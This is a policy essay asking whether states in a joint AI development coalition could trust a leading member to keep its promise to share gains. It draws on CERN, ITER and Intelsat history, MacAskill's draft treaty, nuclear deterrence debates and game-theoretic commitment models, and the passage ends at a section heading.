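# Could members of an AI coalition trust a promise to share the gains once one of them holds a decisive lead?

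## What would coalition members be promised, and what counts as a decisive lead?

Several writers on AI governance have proposed that a group of states, usually the United States and its allies, build the most advanced AI systems together instead of leaving the work to one government or a few private companies. They take older joint ventures as models. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, pools its members' money to run accelerators that few of them could afford alone. ITER is a fusion reactor that a group of states is building in France. Intelsat, which the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964, owned and managed a global network of communications satellites. Members of such bodies get something back for what they pay in, and under the AI proposals a state that contributes to the project would likewise receive a share of what the project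 yields.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to give its owner power over every other country, which nobody expected of a communications satellite. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that now earns people a living. The expectation is stronger still for superintelligence, AI well beyond that level. If such a system let one member, most likely the United States, ignore the rest, the others would be relying on a promise from a partner that no longer needed them. This section calls a member in that position, or on course for it, the leader. Whether the others could trust the leader depends first on what it had promised and how strong it had really become.

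### Gains and power

Gain-sharing divides the profit, model access and new technology that AI yields. Power-sharing gives members control over the AI itself or over decisions about it. For example, a country that receives a yearly payment from the project has a gain, while a country whose consent the project needs before releasing a new model has power, even if it receives no money.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things that leading AI states or companies could share: the resources for building AI (computing power, data, training for engineers), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Money gives recipients the most choice over how to use it, but it may do little for a country that wants to help develop AI. Resources serve that country better, but sharing them also spreads the ability to build AI,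 which others may not want.

A member worried about a broken promise would care most about which of these the leader can take back. The leader can simply stop paying money. Access to models depends on the form. A provider that serves a model over the internet can cut a customer off in an afternoon, whereas a country with its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model for as long as it has the chips. Access over the internet is a gain, while holding the weights comes close to power. Military protection varies in much the same way. A pledge of defence by the leader's forces leaves the member dependent on the leader, while missile-warning or cyber-defence systems in the member's own hands make it less so. Votes are power, at least on paper. The line between gains and power is blurry, since a large enough payment that the leader could never take back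 would let a weak state buy strength of its own.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Most proposals on this scale are general. An exception is the draft treaty that the philosopher William MacAskill appended to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls it work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

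The treaty would set up an organisation with nine founding states. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included for their role in the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes will make it easier for China to take part. Taiwan and China could both buy in later.

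| Holder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its equity |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their equity |
| States in good standing | 10% | Half split equally by country, half by population |
| Non-founding states, companies and individuals | 23% | Buy in stages as the project needs capital |

Members share the profit in proportion to what they invested. On a profit of $100 billion, the United States would receive $52 billion and the other eight founders $15 billion in total, or a little under $2 billion each if they split it evenly. The reserved tenth is a slight exception to the rule, because states in good standing apparently pay nothing for it. If everyone else pays the same price per share, the United States provides about 58% of the capital and receives 52% of the profit.

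Members receive a share of the profits, may buy frontier AI chips, and have some influence over the project's decisions. In return, they agree not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) outside the project, unless the project approves and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably kept to the same limit, without permission to exceed it, and has not attacked members. It then receives its fraction of the profits, paid access to the models that the project opens up, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody will use the AI to violate its sovereignty. States that are neither members nor in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

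Private companies would develop the models under contract, and the organisation would own them. Half of the computing power, however, would be in the United States, so MacAskill adds kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American seizure. His draft is an interim arrangement that the members would later replace. Votes would follow equity, whereas in the original Intelsat each member's voting share depended on how much it used the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

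He chose 52% because he thinks it is feasible. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it dominates anyway. This is a sensible way to get agreement, but it bases the split on bargaining power at the time of signing, which the technology the project is meant to build could change.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers the allies less. He proposes a US-led public-private partnership between liberal democracies and the leading AI and chip companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Partner countries in that programme sit in three tiers, which reflect how much they paid, how much technology they receive, whether their firms may bid for subcontracts and how early they get access. Subcontracts are a benefit in themselves, and the part of a joint project's work that goes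 to a member's industry is called its workshare. Belfield thinks it likely that the US government would make the decisions and that the allies would be free to complain and to leave. The allies would share in the gains but have very little formal power. Even so, he ranks this arrangement ahead of private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility.

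The third possibility is to leave AI with private companies and let foreigners own shares in them. Clare and colleagues mention a multilateral fund, or an "AI Growth Bond", that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. This needs no treaty among developers and no joint laboratory. But foreign shareholders would have a claim on a company that answers to the government of the country it operates in.

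### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive lead, which most of the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, is an advantage large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and to keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition of this kind. Both conditions are demanding. A state that could win any confrontation this year but expects its rivals to catch up next year has only a temporary advantage.

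A large commercial lead falls well short of a decisive one. A country whose companies sell most of the world's AI services would grow rich and could pressure its customers, but it could not order a nuclear-armed rival to give up territory. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave a present-day example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States still cannot impose its will on questions Russia cares about enough, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war.

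*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws the line in the same place. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would stay intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. Only the monopoly is a decisive lead in the full sense. Reaching superintelligence first does not guarantee such a lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that getting there a week before China would not automatically bring American supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

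### The dispute over whether one is possible

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws on proponents' writings to set out the argument that a lead in AI could become decisive, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". The argument has three steps. First, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so each advance speeds up the next and a small lead widens until no competitor can close it. Second, the leader uses that research capacity to develop weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to respond, and missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear salvo. Third, it uses or threatens to use them to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its lead permanent. The paper also describes two rival views. In the first, AI automates a great deal of work without overturning the military balance. In the second,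 humanity loses control of superintelligence, so no leader remains to keep or break a promise.

Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle in the second and third steps. A short formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, shows how it works. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile once the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

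where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the outlay that the attempt requires. Put D at 100 and I at 1, purely for illustration. With even odds of success the prize must be worth more than 102. At a 95% chance it need only exceed about 6, and at 99% about 2. So a state with a decisive lead is, roughly, one that has pushed π close to one. The model itself treats AGI as a different kind of contest, in which the second mover ends up with close to nothing and has no second strike to threaten. That is the very premise that nuclear specialists dispute.

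Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways of taking away an enemy's ability to strike back. The attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications through which leaders order a launch, or build defences that stop whatever survives. Submarines make the first very hard. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender would respond with jamming, decoys and quieter boats. Winter-Levy concedes that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well for stretches of the Cold War. It still did not have every submarine, silo and mobile launcher in its sights at the same time. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end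 nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, adds that if 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States. It also says that most leaders would want a certainty AI cannot supply, which means they would not act on the odds in the formula.

Goldstein and Salib think hacking looks no easier, and wrote in Lawfare in March 2025 that it is "far from obvious" that AGI could defeat nuclear forces. The weapons themselves aren't connected to any network, but the systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed.

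In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives the most detailed reply. He accepts that a disarming strike must meet six requirements at once, from finding the submarines to overcoming the taboo on nuclear use, but argues that expense, more than physics, has prevented countries from meeting them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country intercepting the missiles runs out of money first. If the engineering were automated, the interceptor might cost $100,000. A country planning a disarming strike could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop retaliation, along with radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and fleets of underwater drones to follow the submarines. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

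His numbers don fully support his conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but his example needs a hundredfold saving. In the accounts he cites from two launch companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating those costs entirely would make the product two or three times cheaper. He argues that much of the remaining cost is also desk work and that defence contractors have more to save. He may be right, but the weapons would still have to be built, launched and tested while the other side watched.

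The sceptics have the stronger case if rivals get years to respond. Their case weakens if AI progress becomes too fast to allow that, as Lalwani concedes. Patell and Guest similarly find it "not at all clear" that a decisive lead will be possible, but they add that governments may act on the fear of one anyway.

No state holds a decisive lead in late 2026. American companies are ahead in AI development, but a gap in test scores or release dates doesn't establish a decisive lead, because neither measures what a government could do to an opponent's arsenal. The American lead also belongs to several competing firms, which the US government buys from but does not command. Patell and Guest put the ceiling on its defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at $200 million. The first satellite of the planned American radar constellation, part of the hardware Pimpale describes, is due to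 launch in 2028, so even on his account the danger is some years off.

The nuclear argument does not fully cover coalition members, because deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons, and only on matters they would risk a nuclear war over. Of MacAskill's nine founders, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and the British submarines carry American Trident missiles. Japan or the Netherlands could not threaten nuclear retaliation over an unpaid dividend, and Britain would not. The leader would need far less power to walk away from a profit-sharing agreement with its allies than to disarm Russia and China. Subnuclear dominance might be enough, or the ability to finish the project without them. The promise is hardest to trust once the leader has a decisive lead, but the leader could break it well before then.

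### The vocabulary of a broken promise

Suppose a farmer wants to sink a deep well on his land but cannot pay for it alone. He offers his neighbours half the water permanently if they help.

The offer suits him while he needs their money. Once the well is running and he needs nothing more from them, he would do better to keep all the water. His promise suffers from *time inconsistency*, meaning that it is in his interest to make it now but won't be in his interest to keep it later.

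The neighbours can foresee this. If they refuse to pay, nobody digs the well and everyone keeps hauling water from the river, although all of them, including the farmer, would have preferred a well with the water split in half. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that all sides want fails because one side cannot commit now to keeping its promise later. The river is the neighbours' *outside option*, the best they can get without the agreement. If the farmer waits until the water flows and then proposes to discuss the split again, he is asking for *renegotiation*.

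*Exit* means leaving and taking one's contribution along, as when a neighbour drives home with her drilling rig before the well is finished. What exit achieves depends on *leverage*, the loss a member can impose by withholding something the other side still needs. If the pump breaks every spring and only she makes the parts, she has leverage for as long as that lasts. A neighbour who contributed cash that the farmer has already spent has no leverage. The farmer could also lay a pipe to the first neighbour's house, with a valve he cannot reach. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step taken now that makes breaking the promise later very hard or impossible.

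Partners in an AI coalition contribute money, chips, researchers and market access, and the leader may end up with a system that can replace some or all of these. Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat recommended the organization as a model and listed details to be settled in later work, including whether it is technically feasible to enforce the members' commitments even if one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage.

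## Why has sharing by contribution held in science and satellite consortia?

Governments paid into CERN, ITER and Intelsat for decades and, apart from quarrels over cost and a few walkouts, got roughly what the treaties offered. But no member ever came close to a decisive lead over its partners, so these histories cannot settle whether anyone could enforce a promise against a member that had one. The AI proposals assume that similar promises would hold again, which depends on why the earlier ones held.

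### Two science projects

The 1953 treaty that founded CERN based members' contributions on their net national income over recent years, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*. For 2024, CERN's *Member States' Contributions* put Germany at 21.1%, or about 258 million Swiss francs, and Bulgaria at 0.4%, or under 5 million. The members approve a new scale every year. In return, their physicists use the accelerators and their firms can bid for contracts. The research is available to everyone, because the treaty requires CERN to publish its results and bars it from military work. The World Wide Web, which began at CERN, went into the public domain in 1993, free for anyone to use whether or not their country had contributed. Members have largely kept to the arrangement for seventy years. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and the laboratory carried on without it. CERN divides only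 the costs among its members and gives its main product away, so no member has a separate share of the discoveries that the others could withhold.

ITER, the international fusion project, has had more difficulty. It grew out of a US-Soviet summit in Geneva in 1985, after which the United States, Russia, Europe and Japan designed the reactor together. The European Union, as host, now pays nearly half the construction cost. The other six members contribute about 9% each, mostly by manufacturing components, and every member has access to the resulting know-how.

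Congress ordered the United States to withdraw from ITER because it thought the original $10 billion design was too expensive, VOA reported. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) also cites concerns about how the project was run. In June 1998 Senate appropriators already wrote of ITER's "demise". The energy secretary signed a one-year extension that September so that researchers could finish work in progress, according to AIP, but Congress provided only enough money to wind up American participation. In January 2003, after the remaining partners had settled on a smaller and cheaper machine, President Bush brought the United States back in. China and South Korea joined in the same period and India followed in 2005, according to the National Academies. Congress stayed wary and barred spending on construction until it had held the negotiated agreement for 120 days, as the US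 Code (2014) records. In 2017 Senate appropriators again called for the country to leave, according to AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER*.

So a leading member did abandon its partners, but it did so when the bills were large and the benefits were far off. Bush, quoted in Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003), expected commercial fusion power only "by the middle of this century". The reactor is still under construction and has earned nothing to divide. ITER is therefore some evidence about whether members keep promises to pay, but very little about whether they keep promises to share. In an AI coalition, the temptation would probably come later, once the gains had arrived and the leader no longer wanted to divide them.

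### The satellite bargain

Intelsat comes closer, because it had a dominant member and a product that people paid for. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out its first terms. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the estimated $200 million cost, called its quota, as bills fell due, and owned the same percentage of the satellites. Users paid a charge for each unit of capacity, and the part that covered the capital and a return on it went to members in proportion to their quotas. A member with a 2% quota would have put in $4 million and collected 2% of that part of the charges. Members could also use inventions from the project's contracts in Intelsat equipment without paying royalties, except for inventions related to rockets.

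They largely kept these terms. The first satellite flew in April 1965, eight months after the signing, and the network reached every continent by 1969. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001. The main strain came in 1984, when President Reagan allowed American companies to set up rival international systems, although the White House's *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (1984) still cited the country's obligations under the treaty.

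The terms changed over time. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States held a majority of the votes, and the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), an American company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system. The Europeans accepted this on condition that definitive terms would follow.

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the country had a monopoly of the rockets and the communications technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the temporary one. Forethought reports that the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they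 could not. They bargained as a bloc instead. When the Americans proposed separate talks with each country, Ambassador Ortona replied that the Europeans were "determined to negotiate in common", according to papers that the State Department later published. The interim terms may well reflect both the expected decline in the American lead and the reason that COMSAT News (1969) gave, which was that the technology was moving too fast for anyone to foresee what a permanent agreement would need.

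The 1964 promise committed the members only to a report by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards. The new terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to contribute to policy. The text set no future voting share and no date for COMSAT's departure. The report could even cover whether to make the interim arrangements permanent. Those arrangements stayed in force until something replaced them, so the United States lost nothing by delay, and its negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper for the 1969 conference, still proposed to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present".

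The others got a much better outcome than this wording guaranteed. The definitive treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. It capped any member's vote at 40%, however much that member used the system. It also ended COMSAT's management contract after six years and set out a procedure for members who wanted their own satellites. The United States could have blocked the treaty, since approval required states holding two thirds of the quotas and the American quota alone was more than half.

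European strength only partly explains why the United States agreed to give up its majority. When the conference settled the text in May 1971, Europe had not yet launched a communications satellite. Its first went up in 1974 on an American rocket, and its own launcher came later still. The United States therefore made the concession while its partners still depended on it for launches. By then it had achieved its main aims, which were early control over the choice of satellite and a working global network before the Soviet Union had one. Washington also wanted the system to win friends in the Cold War, and keeping control would have undermined that aim. And it expected to lose its lead anyway, so it gave up less by conceding in 1971 than it would have if American officials had believed they could dominate satellites forever.

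### When time works for the leader

Intelsat's weaker members could accept poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. The United States gave up little by promising that negotiation, since it would probably have had to make concessions later anyway, so neither side had to rely on the other's good character.

If the leader's advantage grows instead, because its AI speeds up its own research, the same arrangement works against its partners. The interim terms may then be the best they will ever get, and the conference to replace those terms will meet when the leader needs its partners least. The 1964 wording promised little more than another round of bargaining, so the same wording in an AI treaty could produce the opposite result. MacAskill's draft treaty carries this risk because it is also an interim arrangement, to be replaced later. Forethought concedes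 that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance increases. This deserves more weight than Forethought gives it, since the expected American decline is a large part of why the original bargain made sense to both sides.

Nobody yet knows whether one country's lead in AI would grow or shrink. If followers keep catching up, as they eventually did with satellites, allies might do well to accept modest interim terms and wait. But they would have to choose before they knew, and if they guessed wrong, they could not later get the terms they had passed up.

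### What made the promises easy to keep

The three projects had more in common than formulas for dividing costs.

| Condition | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results arrive slowly | Years or decades for each machine | No fusion power after four decades | No: first satellite within a year, global coverage within five |
| Members share the knowledge | Published for anyone | Open to all members | Free to members for Intelsat equipment, except rockets |
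| Members pay in instalments | Yearly | Over the years of construction, mostly in components | As costs fall due |
| No member can coerce another with the output | Yes | Yes | Largely, since armed forces had separate satellites |
| The strongest member needs the others | Yes, for about four fifths of the budget | Yes, for most of the cost | Yes, for ground stations, radio frequencies and callers |
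| How far ahead the strongest member is | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Far ahead, but all sides expected the lead to shrink |

Three cases cannot show how much each condition mattered, particularly since people remember these three because they lasted. Intelsat suggests that slow results are helpful but not essential, since its members kept to their terms even though it produced a working service almost at once. Unlike the two science projects, Intelsat also had a member that could have built the satellites alone, so its last two rows probably matter most to an AI coalition.

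The United States needed other members because a telephone call from New York to Paris is useless unless somebody in Paris can answer it. Even after the satellites reached orbit, the United States still needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where every country had one vote.

### The same conditions in an AI project

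Payment by instalments is the condition in the table that carries over most easily to an AI coalition. Chips, electricity and salaries cost money every year, and MacAskill's outside investors would buy in by stages. A member that saw the leader cheating could stop paying and lose only what it had already put in.

But partners can hurt the leader by stopping payment only while it needs their next instalment. Suppose, for illustration, that the next AI system costs $200 billion to build. If the current one earns a profit of $100 billion, the United States gets $52 billion under MacAskill's split and needs its partners' money. If the profit is $400 billion, it gets $208 billion and can pay for the whole system itself. Satellite networks also needed new capital for each generation, but their revenue never gave one member enough money to do without the rest.

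A joint AI project could sell its models soon after training them, as companies already do. Intelsat's experience suggests that quick sales alone need not break a sharing agreement. A sudden jump in capability is more worrying, because the leader could stop needing its partners within one round of development. Intelsat's members had almost four years between the first satellite and the first conference on new terms, and four more before those terms took effect. An AI coalition might have much less time to notice a change and respond.

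The way these consortia share knowledge mostly doesn't carry over to AI. CERN can publish everything because its results, such as the mass of a particle, give no country a military advantage. A frontier AI project would guard its model weights closely, as MacAskill's draft provides. The nearest precedent is Intelsat's exception for rockets. Members shared what came out of the satellite contracts but excluded rocket technology, because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a nuclear warhead. Rocket technology had the greatest military value, and Europe could not yet make it. Model weights would almost certainly fall under a similar exception. American export controls also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Forethought proposes giving full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. That might work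 for Britain or Canada, but members with limited access would depend on the leader for a system they had helped to pay for.

AI most clearly fails the condition that no member can use the output to coerce another. In 1964 the Pentagon explored a joint military and commercial satellite system, and Sweden and Austria said they could not take part if half of it was reserved for American military needs. The planners could easily solve this by building separate satellites. The definitive treaty ruled out military use of Intelsat's specialised services and left national security satellites outside its rules. An AI model is harder to divide. The same system could help a company find flaws in its software and help an intelligence agency find flaws in an ally's power grid, and a government with access to the weights could secretly run a second copy for the agency. Forethought suggests that AI might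 monitor such use, but calls this "far from certain".

AI also doesn't need foreign participation to work. A country could use it at home for medicine, engineering and weapons research, though it would lose sales abroad, which might be a serious loss.

### AI as a commercial good, and the need for allies' chips

Forethought has two replies to this comparison. The first is that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did communications satellites, so a leader would want customers and investors more than people to rule. The second is that the AI market is far larger. Forethought cites estimates of about $23 billion for satellite communications and over $600 billion for AI, so even a small percentage could be worth a great deal to an ally.

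This is a good reason to expect allies to sign, but a weaker reason to expect the leader to keep its word, because a larger prize also makes it more profitable to keep everything. A technology can also be mainly commercial and still decide wars. If 95% of AI use consisted of accounting, customer service and drug design, the other 5% could give the leader the power to dictate terms. Forethought itself expects the military uses of AGI to matter more than those of satellites.

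The second reply is stronger. In the 1960s the United States needed foreign cooperation but no foreign technology. For AI it relies on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking equipment, and on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Forethought calls their contributions "currently irreplaceable" and adds that important research talent is not exclusively American. Allies therefore start with more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, and they could reasonably hold out for better terms than a minority vote and a promise of talks. But MacAskill's draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so not every supplier would take part in negotiating those terms.

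Allies could also lose that bargaining power. Forethought notes that the position would change if the United States built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The United States needed foreign ground stations for as long as it wanted to carry foreign calls, but a chip already installed in Texas keeps working if its supplier falls out with the US government. Allies would have the most bargaining power before they delivered the chips, when they would also know least about how far ahead the United States would get.

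## Why would a promise to share weaken as one member pulls ahead?

A country that has shipped its chipmaking machines to the United States has done its part of the bargain but is still waiting for most of what it expects in return. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains since the 1970s, mostly in work on taxes, inflation and war. In their accounts, the stronger side can break its word without being greedy or dishonest, so choosing a well-meaning partner does not remove the problem. These accounts rest on assumptions about how fast power shifts and who foresees the shift, and nobody yet knows how well those assumptions fit AI.

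### Why good intentions are not enough

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can leave everyone worse off if it always does what looks best at the time, even if it wants what the public wants and knows what its policies will do. Patents are an example. Before an invention exists, the government gains by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, because the promise gets them to pay for research. Once the invention exists, that money has already been spent, and the public would be better off if anyone could copy the product, so a government deciding afresh would cancel the patent.

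The conflict arises because people act on what they expect. A policy that the government carries out next year has two effects:

total effect = effect from next year on + effect on what people do this year because they expect it

A government drawing up its plans this year counts both effects. By next year people have already acted, so the government counts only the first effect, and its best choice may change. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already done and that the government will choose later policies in the same way. The plan that looked best at the outset is often inconsistent. It is consistent only if expectations don't change what people do early on, or if those early actions make no difference.

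In an AI coalition, the leader's policy is the share it gives the other members, and the members' early action is their contribution. While the United States is still raising capital, promising a larger share brings in more of it. After the members have contributed, a larger share only reduces what the leader keeps. This happens even though the government in the model considers the whole future, because it has no reason to count the effect of its choice on decisions that people have already made.

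Still, governments do honour patents, and Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously propose cancelling them. Governments probably honour them because they want further inventions, and inventors would stop trusting the promise of a patent if existing ones were cancelled. A leader that expected to need its partners for the next AI system would have the same reason to share its gains. But unlike a government, which always needs inventors, the leader might find that AI lets it do without its partners.

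### Bargaining with a rising power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two states would fight when both would do better to settle. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and its rival would like to accept, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it will demand whatever its strength allows. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can, even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wanted to assure Austria that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the assurance would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth offering.

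The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to rival states in the years before one of them develops superintelligence. America's allies would be in a milder version of Austria's position. They would not start a war over profit shares, but they would have to accept whatever terms the United States offered once it no longer needed them.

Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change, so getting to know each other better would not help. Real governments are less predictable. Patell and Guest, writing about how the United States could reassure its adversaries, point out that officials change and that people who acquire enormous power may come to want different things from it. They also argue that sacrifices made to show goodwill before a government gains its lead prove little, because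 a government that plans to exploit its lead has even more reason to avoid trouble until it has one. A president who signs a sharing treaty in good faith therefore cannot guarantee that whoever is in office when the profits arrive will honor it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of preventive wars, coups and civil wars, and worked out when it makes a deal impossible. Two sides divide an income that arrives every period. B is the value today of all that income, present and future. Either side can also stop cooperating and secure something on its own, worth M₁ to the first side and M₂ to the second, but doing so wastes part of the total. The discount factor δ is what one unit of next period's income is worth today. If the first side is growing stronger, no deal can hold at time t when

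δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the stronger party's fallback improves between this period and the next. The right side is the surplus from cooperating, which is what the two have together beyond what each could secure alone. The deal fails if power shifts within one period by more than cooperation is worth.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project earns 100 a period and δ is 0.9, which makes B 1,000. The United States could secure 400 by going alone, and its allies could secure 350 by building a rival project, so cooperation adds 250. If the American figure will rise to 500 next period, the left side is 50, which is below 250, and a deal is possible. If it will rise to 800, the left side is 320 and no deal can hold. In that case the allies still want at least 350, but the United States can credibly offer only 280. This consists of the current period's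 100 and a promise of the 200 that it could not later take for itself, which is worth 180 today. The allies could not believe a promise to split the total 600 to 400, even though that split would leave both sides better off than going alone.

An AI project might well be worse off than this, because Powell assumes the same income in every period, whereas AI's largest gains would probably come late. If the project earned only 20 in its first period, the United States could credibly offer just 200.

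The deal breaks down only if the allies have a better alternative. If their rival project were worth 100 instead of 350, they would accept 280 or even less, and the coalition would go ahead on terms that favoured the leader. So weak members may end up in a poor but lasting bargain, which outsiders could easily mistake for a successful one.

The historical evidence for this comes mostly from wars and is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon also says it is hard to argue that this logic alone produced the First World War. The models show how a promise can fail between sensible, well-informed governments, but not how often it does. Allies with decades of trade and shared defence may be less prone to such failures than Austria and Russia were.

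Fearon does mention that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it to others, since its rival then has less to fear. In the classical balance of power, states that won territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. In an AI coalition, the leader would similarly share power early, while it still wanted something in return.

### What keeps the leader paying

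Coalition members deal with the leader year after year, so they can punish a breach. Suppose the leader earns 100 a period from AI and owes the members 40 of it. If it stops paying, the members can withhold things it still needs, which costs it c in every later period. The leader's discount factor is again 0.9.

A leader that keeps paying has 60 a period, which is worth 600 today. One that stops has the full 100 now and 100 − c in each later period, worth 1,000 − 9c in total. It does at least as well by paying when 600 ≥ 1,000 − 9c, which simplifies to

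0.9c ≥ 40

More generally, the members can hold the leader to a payment of at most 0.9c.

| AI income per period | Loss members can impose (c) | Payment under a 40% promise | Most they can secure | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 54 | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 27 | No |
| 1,000 | 60 | 400 | 54, or 5.4% of income | No |

The members' leverage stays at 60 from the first row to the last while the income grows tenfold, so they can no longer defend a 40% share. A promise of a fixed 40 would survive, but it would give them only 4% of the total.

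The formula does not include how much the other members contributed. The leader faces the same choice whether they financed half the project or a tenth of it, and their past contributions help them only if the leader needs more of what they provided. The share they can sustain therefore depends on their leverage.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the other shareholders would together have to be able to cost the United States about $53 billion a year to secure their 48% of a $100 billion profit. If the profit rose to $400 billion, they would have to be able to impose a loss of about $213 billion. They would also have to be willing to do so, even though it would usually hurt them too.

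### Working back from the last payment

Suppose everyone knows that the United States will need nothing more from its partners after the fifth period. It then loses nothing by refusing to pay in the fifth period, so its partners, who foresee this, contribute nothing in that period. The United States therefore has no reason to pay in the fourth period, since its partners will contribute nothing in the fifth whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first periods, so the project never starts.

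In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round is the last, but it can survive if they don't know and care enough about the future (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, their RAND study of whether two countries would hold back from racing, treats AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, leaving no later rounds in which to punish cheating. That fits a leader whose advantage is decisive. If AI keeps improving by stages and the leader still needs help with each one, the game continues after AGI arrives.

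The promise unravels completely only if members contribute solely to earn later payments. A country that sells chips at a profit would keep selling them even without a share in the project, so it always has something to withhold. If its leverage lasts through the fifth period, the leader keeps paying through the fourth.

Perhaps more often, members would still contribute, but less. A promise of 40 a period, starting next period, is worth 360 today if the leader keeps it forever and the members discount the future as the leader does. If they expect the payments to stop after three, it is worth about 98, so they would refuse to put in 200. They might instead ask for cash on delivery, or for access to the current models before they ship the next batch of machines. The leader also loses, because it could have had the 200 of investment if it had been able to bind itself to keep paying.

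Some contributions also bring forward the point at which the leader stops sharing. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because, according to Fearon, it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. An ally that makes chips would run a similar risk by helping the United States build chip factories. It might reasonably sell the United States chips but hesitate to help with the factories, because they would permanently reduce its leverage.

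### Agreeing before anyone knows the winner

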